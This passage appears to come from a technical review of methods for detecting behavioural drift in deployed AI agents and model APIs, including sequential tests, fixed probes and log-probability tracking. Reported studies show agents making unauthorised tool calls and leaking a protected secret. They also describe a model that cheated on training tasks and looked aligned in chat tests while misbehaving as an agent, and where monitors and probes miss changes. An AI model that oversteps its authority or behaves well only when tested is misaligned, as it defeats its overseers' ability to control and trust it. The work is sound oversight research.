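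For example, suppose the monitor is testing whether the agent has begun to apologise more. For simplicity, let the function score a message 1 if it contains an apology and 0 otherwise. Six of the 30 calibration messages contain an apology, so the average calibration score is 0.2. A new message with an apology gives a return of 0.8 and multiplies the wealth by 1.4, while one without an apology gives a return of −0.2 and multiplies it by 0.9.

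If 20% of new messages still contain an apology, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, as in any fair bet. If the share has risen to 50%, the average multiplier is 1.15.

The monitor can change its scoring function any number of times, provided it chooses each function before observing the message it will bet on. If the agent's behaviour has not changed, the monitor's classifier will still pick up some meaningless difference between earlier and later messages. But the next message comes from the same distribution as the calibration messages, so on average it will score no higher than they do.

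### What the false-alarm guarantee requires

The bets would be exactly fair if the monitor used the true average score before the change, but it has only an estimate from the calibration set. If 25% of normal messages contain an apology but only 20% of the calibration messages do, the average multiplier is 1.025, which gives the monitor a small edge even though nothing has changed. With 30 calibration messages, a sampling error of this size would be common.

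The average run length is therefore guaranteed to reach its target only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues do not prove what size is sufficient.

The theorem requires the new observations to be independent of one another and to follow the same distribution until the change. The calibration set must be an independent random sample from that distribution, and the monitor must never use it to choose the function. Otherwise a classifier could learn to give the calibration messages low scores, and every new message would then look suspicious. The functions must be bounded and come from a class simple enough that their calibration averages all approach the true averages together. The theorem also places a technical condition on the distribution of alarm times.

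In simulations, the average run length exceeded its target in every setting except one, which had only 10 calibration observations and a target of 10,000. An operator who wants very rare alarms should therefore use more calibration data. The simulated observations were independent, but an agent's steps often depend on earlier ones, so these results don't establish how often the monitor would raise false alarms on raw tool calls.

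The method in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* ranks each new observation among all those so far, so it does not need a separate calibration set. It can learn the score used for ranking from the data. If nothing has changed and the observations are independent, every rank is equally likely, whatever their distribution, so the false-alarm guarantee holds exactly rather than asymptotically. But observations from after a change also join the comparison. If the change comes early, they soon outnumber the old ones, and the new behaviour stops looking unusual.

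### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of representing the data. One adaptive monitor used embeddings, and another used a smaller set of features extracted from them. A third used concepts, meaning yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 mini proposed after examining the data, such as whether a review mentions a restaurant's atmosphere. An ensemble averaged the wealth of the embedding and concept monitors, which preserves the guarantee. Every monitor had 30 calibration observations, and the researchers compared the monitors' delays at the same target run lengths.

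| Data | Change | Fastest | Second fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Concepts | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Ensemble | Concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble | Concepts |
| Clinical notes | Provider updated the model | Ensemble and embeddings took the top two places | |

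In the reviews, monitoring concepts detected the change fastest because a single question could isolate it, whereas an embedding spreads it over 384 numbers that also vary for many irrelevant reasons. The concept monitor was only slightly slower than an ideal one that was told in advance how the embeddings would shift. It also beat a fixed monitor that looked for reviews similar to a sentence its designers had written to describe the change. That sentence, about ambiance and decor, was a poor guide to how the embeddings shifted.

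Concepts were also the fastest single representation for the birds, again because one visible attribute had changed. The language model often proposed exactly the right question for yellow bills. For white crowns, it sometimes proposed the opposite question, whether the bird had a dark head, which worked just as well. All the adaptive monitors had similar delays on white crowns, probably because such a large change is easy to learn in any representation. The ensemble was slightly faster still.

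The clinical test used a real update to an AI scribe, a system that drafts notes for clinicians to correct. Rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, use the scribe. The vendor updated its model on February 25, 2026 and disclosed nothing specific about the update except the date. The researchers took 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation consisted of the edits a clinician had made to the draft.

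All the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. This time embeddings did better than concepts, because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts and made them more concise. An embedding captures many differences at once, while the concept monitor tracks at most four questions at a time.

The concepts were still useful for interpreting the change. In one run, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. Across all runs, concepts about unneeded content fell from 79% of notes to 60% on average, while those about adding or correcting clinical details rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. GPT-4.1 mini produced these labels, and nobody had labelled the notes independently. But the fall in unneeded content matches reports from many of the rheumatologists that the drafts had become better organised and contained less irrelevant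 material.

A typical run of the concept monitor cost $13.59 in model fees on the clinical notes and $2.26 on the reviews. The model that answers the monitor's questions must stay the same, because an unannounced update to it could look like a change in the notes.

These experiments show that learning what to measure can speed up detection, but they favour the method in some ways. The researchers built each stream by drawing observations at random from separate pools for before and after the change. This made the change sudden and removed most of the dependence that a live agent's successive observations would have. None of the streams contained an agent's tool calls.

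The clinical case also shows why a monitor that uses a learned measure still needs its baseline updated. The monitor raised alarms about an update to the scribe that clinicians generally welcomed. To stop further alarms about the same improvement, the hospital would have to collect a new calibration set and decide which notes from the updated scribe were good enough to count as normal.

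## The view that the agent should be tested with fixed prompts

Most of the monitors described so far observe an agent at work, so a change in what users ask for can look like a change in the agent. To rule out that explanation, an operator can repeatedly give the agent fixed prompts or tasks, called probes. If its responses to the probes change, the users cannot be the cause.

### The case for holding inputs constant

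The operator of the email agent might save 200 old customer requests and run the agent on them every week, in a test environment that doesn't deliver the messages. Suppose the share of email calls in live use doubles from 10% to 20%. If the share on the saved requests doubles too, something about the agent has changed. If it stays at 10%, a change in the customers' requests is the more likely explanation.

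Comparing responses to the same request also removes the variation between requests, so a smaller sample is often enough. Probes can also cover rare situations. For example, the operator doesn't have to wait until a customer asks for another customer's address to learn whether the agent would still refuse to give it.

Probes don't require access to logs, so outsiders such as regulators and business customers can use them too. They can send probes to any model with an API, the interface through which software queries it.

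### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. One set asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step.

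In the first version of the paper, every number tested was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June one almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence that it had lost ability. The March version still did well on the later, balanced set of primes and composites, perhaps because the composites in that set were easier. More than half of the composites in the range are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30.

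Both sides agree that the responses changed, which is all a drift test needs to show. Testing one kind of arithmetic problem isn't enough to tell whether the model also became worse.

### The behavioural shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a sequential test. The auditor sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one. A scoring function then gives each response a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If the baseline model scores b and the current one b′, an e-process multiplies its wealth by

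(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a neural network that the test trains on earlier scores to tell the two models apart. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative. The test again raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which limits false alarms to 5%.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest shift the auditor will ignore. Richter and colleagues measure a shift by the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If ε is 0.02, the test divides the wealth by 1.0202 after every prompt. An average gap of 0.05 then gives an average multiplier of 1.05/1.0202 = 1.029, and the wealth tends to grow. If the average gap is only 0.01, the average multiplier is 0.990, and the gambler loses money on average. Without a tolerance, the test would eventually detect any difference in scores that the network could learn, however trivial.

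The researchers first fine-tuned three models to undo their safety training, which produced ten altered versions of each. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. When both sets of responses came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its average toxicity rose each time. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the shift produced by changing the original model's sampling settings, and the test detected all five versions. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each version's actual shift. At two settings where the tolerance exceeded the estimated shift, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm. That is more than 5%, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least three alarms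 in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

The translation test used a tolerance of 0.0072, the shift produced by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompt. Replacing Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, raised the average translation score from 0.17 to 0.30. The test detected the replacement in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. It detects changes in either direction, so it raised an alarm even though the scores had improved.

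Choosing the tolerance by comparison with a harmless change is sensible, but the auditor still needs a good scoring function. Richter and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable one for behaviours such as deception. The test can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

### Later audits

One response to the backdoor problem is to let the auditor search for failures. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) allows the auditor to choose each prompt based on earlier results and stop at any time. It tests two opposing claims, that the system has no failure modes and that the auditor will find one. This method suits a search for failures, but an auditor who uses different prompts each time cannot directly compare new results with past ones. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*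 (2026) extends sequential audits to several streams of data at once.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also applies sequential tests to model APIs. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends an endpoint (one provider's service for one model) 800 short requests from a fixed set every few hours. It converts the responses into vectors, measures their distance from the first batch, and accumulates the evidence with e-values. After an alarm, the latest batch becomes the new baseline.

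In controlled trials, the monitor detected each of four changes in the next batch: a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision. It took 18 batches to detect a small cut in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The monitor compares every later batch with the first, so an unrepresentative first batch could make all the later ones look changed.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests gateways, services that pass requests to models, for secret model substitutions. In the experiment, 30% of requests went to a different model. An e-process detected the diversion more than 99% of the time, after an average of about 28 queries for a different-sized model from the same family and 68 for an unrelated one. When only the temperature differed, the e-process detected the change in about 1% of runs.

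### Tracking a model through one token

Before a language model generates each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these log-probabilities to monitor a model very cheaply. They send the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Fine-tuning and similar modifications usually affect all of a model's weights, so even this arbitrary prompt can reveal a change.

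The log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because a server processes each request together with others. Chauvin and colleagues therefore repeat the query and average the results for each token. Their test statistic is

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

Suppose one token's mean moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another's from −2.00 to −1.90. The differences are 0.06 and 0.10, so S is 0.08. To check whether chance could explain this, the test pools all the samples and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S of at least 0.08.

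The researchers compared this method with two others on 290 modified versions of five small models. One of the others compares how many of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions the models answer correctly. The other, model equality testing, compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The table gives each method's accuracy as the probability that a modified model produces a larger test statistic than an unmodified one, so guessing would score 0.5.

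| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the advantage in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking was also more sensitive to most small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one in 1,000 of a model's weights, whereas model equality testing needed half to be removed.

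Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's samples with the previous day's and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of these changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable.

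Nobody confirmed these changes. The researchers mention contacting four providers, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details. The threshold is strict, but without a record of the true changes we can't calculate how many it missed. Comparing adjacent days could also miss a slow change, as any rolling reference can.

### When the API hides its probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) requires only the output token. It looks for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely reply.

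At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. If two tokens tie, the choice varies between requests, but a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make the model choose the same token every time. To find prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, the method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times for a baseline, then samples them again later to check whether the mix of answers has changed.

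The researchers chose to use five border inputs, with three new samples of each. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers, all three samples of an input match a quarter of the time. This happens for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 tests, so using several inputs makes it easier to tell whether the model has started to favour one answer or the samples matched by chance.

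The method reached an accuracy of 0.9 on modified versions of nine models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. The best rival that used only output text reached 0.61 at a similar cost. The researchers also found border inputs on more than three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

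### A changed model need not mean changed conduct

These API tests can detect changes in a model that no user would notice. Log-probability tracking detected a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory. One of its 37 live alarms probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, because the probabilities had stayed the same. When Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

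Such an alarm is a reason to run slower and more expensive tests of the agent's conduct. It doesn't show that the agent now sends more email, let alone that it has broken a rule. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their log-probability method as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in its products and confirmed that the API was unaffected. Sending the fixed prompt "x" to the API every hour would therefore not have detected these changes.

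### Measuring disposition

A test of conduct has to cover the conduct that matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. The test uses 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needs, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question appears in six wordings. Another 35 prompts make harmful requests. A second language model classifies the answers, and Kaplan compares the share of aligned answers before and after a change.

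Kaplan first checks how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Each version of a model answers every question twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. Across 40 pairs, the aligned share on self-interest typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. Chen and colleagues made a simpler check in their ChatGPT study by measuring how often a version gave different answers to the same question.

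Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about three points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons before answering. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen with reasoning switched off, because their answers varied more. For the test of harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, since the one used accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

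To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
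| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75% harmful answers, an operator who tested the model only with reasoning on would have detected no drift, although the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. In a further experiment at this level, 256 tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, cut the drift from 21 points to five. An operator who shortens an agent's reasoning to save money could therefore expose drift that earlier tests missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

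The experiments used two small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, so they don't show how often providers' updates change disposition. The statistics also apply to only a single comparison, so weekly testing would need a sequential version of the test.

### Probing a copy of a live session

Kaplan asks the questions in a new conversation each time, but a coding agent may work for hours in one session. Asking it test questions during the session could change what it does next. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the conversation at a chosen point, adding a test question to the copy, recording the answer and discarding the copy. The original session continues without the question.

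The researchers wanted to know whether long coding sessions change how a model presents itself. When asked about its favourite programming language, a model might answer in a new chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after hours of coding. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the model fully keeps to an assistant's usual manner.

A long context might change the answers whatever it contained. Ding and colleagues therefore ask the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into the same number of turns. They define the drift as

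drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In the first experiment, researchers copied a Claude Code session of 9,643 agent steps at up to 12 points and gave the copies to 23 models. For 17 of the models, the score after the real session was at least 0.30 lower. The drift averaged 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. All 23 models read the same Claude transcript, so this experiment measures their reaction to another agent's session more than the effect of their own work.

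A larger experiment used 57 real sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The drift was already present at the first checkpoint, declined slightly afterwards, and barely changed when the software compacted the conversation to save space. Transcripts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that agentic work in general causes the drift, rather than anything particular to one session.

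The size of the drift is much less certain. The main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points, but scores from five judges from different model families differed on its direction, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges' scores were consistent on which models drifted more, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single figure.

Other behaviour also changed, with mixed results. After the Claude Code session, four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to reply with only a command. Yet models made more accurate tool calls after a real Claude session than after an unrelated one, mainly when continuing the same task. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the useful information in the session, not to the drift. An operator could not have predicted either result from the change in manner alone.

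### What fixed prompts miss

Test questions often look unlike real work. Kaplan asked two language models how likely each question was to come from a test instead of a user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its answers to test questions could stay the same while its conduct elsewhere deteriorates. Kaplan found no sign of this, since answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. But the models tested had no reason to hide drift, so the result is weak evidence about a model that would hide it.

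Chat questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does with tools. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Further safety training on chat prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. For the email agent, a saved customer request that calls for a search and a reply is a better probe than a question about what the agent would do.

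Even realistic tasks can miss faults that depend on the state of a live session. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a probe that started a new session would never have triggered it. ContextEcho would probably have missed it too, because it sends copied conversations to a model's API instead of resuming them in Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the three changes each affected different traffic on a different schedule, so one standard probe would have been unlikely to catch them all.

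Some faults affect only a fraction of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025, and which at their worst affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a test of 15 requests would include two or three degraded responses on average, and the normal ones could easily hide them.

An operator can reduce these gaps by running probes through the whole agent, including its tools and memory. But if the memory has grown or the database has changed since the last test, the agent no longer receives the same input. Freezing the memory and database keeps the comparison fair, but the test then cannot detect drift caused by new memories or changed data.

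## Does permitted drift come before violations?

An operator who cares only about violations benefits from a drift alarm only if violations become more likely after it. Violations are usually rare, so a test for a rise in their rate is very slow. Suppose the share of the email agent's tasks that contain a violation doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. With an average run length of one million, the formula ln γ / I gives a delay of about 360,000 tasks. For a doubling of email from 10% to 20% of calls, it gives about 310 calls. If changes in common, permitted actions came before violations, they would be a much faster signal.

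The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations and staged tasks. It shows that permitted drift can precede violations, but not how often it does.

### Drift across sessions and escalation within a task

Many papers use "drift" to mean that an agent moves step by step towards a forbidden action within a single task. For example, it might read customer records, save them to a file and then email the file outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this "safety drift" in *SAFETYDRIFT*. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for cases where an agent refuses a malicious request but then starts carrying it out.

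Escalation can occur without drift across sessions. If an agent escalates in 2% of its tasks every week, the distribution of its behaviour is constant and a drift test should not raise an alarm, even if every violation followed a visible build-up. The email agent could also double its share of email without escalating in any task. Evidence that escalation precedes violations therefore doesn't show that drift precedes them.

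### A simulation in which drift comes first

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated drift using simple decision rules instead of language models. Each of their 200 runs had 300 steps, with 400 decisions per step spread over eight categories, one of which was prohibited. In half the runs, the mix of categories began to change between steps 60 and 139. For the first 70 steps of the change, only the shares of the permitted categories shifted. The prohibited category then grew towards 35% of decisions, and they counted a violation once it passed 10%.

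One monitor tracked the share of prohibited decisions, and the other used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the whole mix of decisions with a fixed reference. Both were set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged runs. The distribution monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the monitor of prohibited decisions.

The 65-step warning depends on the 70-step permitted phase that the researchers built into the runs. A 700-step phase could have produced a warning of several hundred steps, and without the phase the distribution monitor would have lost most of its advantage. Every run that drifted went on to a violation, so the researchers never tested the monitor on drift that stayed harmless.

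"Violation" also has an unusual meaning here. The reference mix already contained 1% prohibited decisions, or about four in every 400, so an operator who bans an action outright would have counted violations from the start, before either monitor could give a warning.

### Predicting violations within a task

Dhodapkar and Pishori tried to predict violations caused by escalation. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, which produced 357 traces. After each step, their system records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk states: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Reading credentials puts the agent in the elevated state. If the agent then makes an irreversible network request, it enters the violated state, which it cannot leave.

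The researchers used 285 traces to estimate the probability of moving between states at each step. An agent in the mild state has a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of becoming elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. An elevated agent has a 7% chance of a violation at the next step. The probability that a mild agent commits a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

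Over five steps, it is 46%. Of the 357 traces, 171 ended without a violation. The model implies that every agent eventually commits one only because it has no state for finishing the task.

The monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task. In communication tasks, an agent in the mild state has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5% from any state. On 72 test traces, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe traces (11.8%). Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe traces.

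| Task type | Traces | Traces with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) |

At these rates, an operator who flagged every data-handling and communication task before it began would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (12%). That is about as accurate as the monitor, and the warning comes earlier. The monitor may therefore have learned mainly which tasks were risky. A better test would be whether it can separate the 80 violating data-handling traces from the 20 safe ones.

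The way states are labelled also makes violations easier to predict. An agent must read sensitive data before it can reach the violated state, and reading that data already puts it in at least the mild state. So part of the warning comes from the definition of a violation. The system also cannot inspect the contents of an email, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, so it may count a properly anonymised summary as a leak. This could help explain the 100% rate in communication tasks.

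Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether a classifier could predict violations without relying on differences between tasks. One agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret its operator had told it to protect. The classifier read the second agent's internal activations before each model call, and Raghav compared each call only with others from the same scenario and round. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.53 at predicting whether the agent would ever leak the secret, 0.75 one call before the leak, and 0.96 at the leaking call itself. The experiment covers only one narrow kind of violation, but it suggests that much of the apparent early warning may disappear once the task is held constant.

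### What base rates do to an alarm

The predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that a violation follows. If p is the share of tasks that end in a violation, s the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

predictive value = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, 36 of 40 alarms were correct, a predictive value of 90%. But more than half of their test traces contained a violation. The table applies the same detection and false-positive rates to settings where violations are rarer.

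| Tasks that end in a violation | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 53% (the test set) | 90% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, notes that the same problem is well known in medicine, where even a good test for a rare condition can give many false alarms.

Serious violations by real agents can be rarer than any of these rates, though minor ones are probably more common. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real session triggered an alert of the highest severity. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations and training, for cybersecurity incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which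 re-identified four known incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

A low predictive value matters less if an alarm only prompts someone to read a few traces than if it stops the agent. In Raghav's experiment, a threshold that flagged about 5% of calls would have interrupted 59% of the episodes in which the agent leaked nothing.

### The first step beyond authorisation

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* more directly labels when an agent first exceeds its authority. Its benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. An agent can exceed its authority by accessing unneeded data, using a forbidden tool, widening the task or continuing after it should have stopped. Each task lists unauthorised calls, and the software compares every tool call's name and arguments with that list. The first match marks the agent's first step beyond authorisation.

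The table shows results for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Runs with an unauthorised call | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43.4% | 91.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.9% | 70.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 23.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 26.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick's low rate partly reflects how little it accomplished. The tasks generally didn't force the models with high rates to overstep, since 86% of the tasks were completed without an unauthorised call in at least one run. But the designers chose tasks that had led trial models to overstep, so the rates apply to a stress test rather than ordinary use.

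The benchmark also gives some evidence that early overreach is only a weak warning of later overreach. Agents tended to collect unauthorised data between 20% and 50% of the way through a trace, and to widen the task or carry on too long between 60% and 80%. If the first kind of overreach led to the others, they should often occur in the same trace, but the correlations between unauthorised data collection and the other kinds were only 0.11 to 0.15.

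The first unauthorised call may also look like ordinary work. Three language models reviewed 600 traces and labelled 97% of first violations as helping advance the task. Their agreement was barely better than chance by one standard measure, partly because they gave nearly every case the same label.

A different labelling rule could put the first violation at a different step. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) marks the first step that departs from the agent's authorised role, goal or evidence, and normally excludes preparatory steps. When a language model relabelled a sample of 21 traces, its labels matched the originals exactly 63% of the time and were within one step 84% of the time. A one-step disagreement matters a lot when the warning comes only three or four steps before the violation.

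### Harmless drift and violations without drift

Even a perfect drift detector would predict violations poorly if most drift were harmless. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a hypothetical trading system that starts to react more strongly to costs. The system never exceeds the limit set by its rules, and its performance may even improve by its own measure of success. A drift test should detect this change, but the change need not lead to a violation.

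Suppose an operator observes 1,000 agents for a month. Of these, 800 do not drift, 180 drift harmlessly, and 20 drift and then commit a violation. A test that detects all the drift and has a 5% false-positive rate raises 240 alarms, and only 20 of them (8%) precede a violation. Eliminating every false positive would raise the share only to 10%, because 180 of the remaining 200 alarms would be correct reports of harmless drift.

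How often the same warning sign comes before a violation can also vary between deployments. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, every agent under pressure dropped a restriction from its queries. At most four of 15 runs went on to contact ineligible people when the prompt stated who was eligible, compared with 13 of 15 when it did not.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of harm rises significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests for rising risk. But if the measure of harm is the rate of rare violations, the operator still has to wait for hundreds of thousands of tasks. Counting blocked attempts might be a useful compromise if they are more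 common than completed violations.

Drift alarms also miss violations that occur without prior drift. In the authorisation benchmark, each model's rate of unauthorised calls varied little across four rounds of runs, with a standard deviation below two percentage points. If an agent overstepped in 57% of runs from its first day, those violations would be part of its baseline and a drift test would not flag them. An isolated violation, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, may also occur without earlier drift. An operator needs rule enforcement for both cases, however good the drift test is.

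### Field data that would answer the question

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose following deployed agents over time and comparing the output of drift monitors with recorded violations. They would also compare their monitor with simpler ones, such as Page–Hinkley. Operators would need to fix the baseline and alarm threshold in advance, and to search for violations as carefully in quiet periods as after alarms. Otherwise, closer scrutiny after alarms would make the alarms look more predictive than they are.

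To measure how often drift is harmless, researchers could calculate the share of alarms followed by a violation within, say, 30 days. They could then compare it with the violation rate in similar 30-day periods without an alarm, for agents doing the same kind of work. If violations followed 10% of alarms and occurred in 5% of alarm-free periods, a study would need about 435 alarms and 435 alarm-free periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

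To measure how often violations occur without earlier drift, researchers would start from each violation and check whether there had been an alarm in the previous 30 days. They would have to allow for coincidence, because if 30% of all days fall in the 30 days after an alarm, about 30% of violations will too, even if drift and violations are unrelated.

An operator who fixes the agent after a drift alarm may prevent a violation, which would make the alarm look false. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the alarms from operators while a rule engine continues to block forbidden calls. The study would count blocked attempts as violations, without the harm of letting them through.

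De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the bank Santander, point out that a company testing its own monitoring system has an incentive to find that it works. They recommend registering the hypotheses in advance, giving outside researchers the right to publish whatever they find, and letting regulators see the raw records.

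## What the choice of measurement lets a test detect

A drift test uses only numbers derived from an agent's behaviour, such as tool counts or judge scores. The instrument that produces these numbers consists of what the operator logs, how software categorises or scores it, and what counts as one observation. A poor instrument can make a change in behaviour undetectable by any test.

### The information limit

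If a change leaves the distribution of the measured quantity the same, no test on that quantity can detect it, even with more data. The test raises alarms exactly as often as it would have without the change.

Most measurements lose only part of the evidence. Let P and Q be the distributions of the agent's raw behaviour before and after a change, and let P_f and Q_f be the corresponding distributions of the measured quantity. The data-processing inequality states that

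KL(Q_f‖P_f) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

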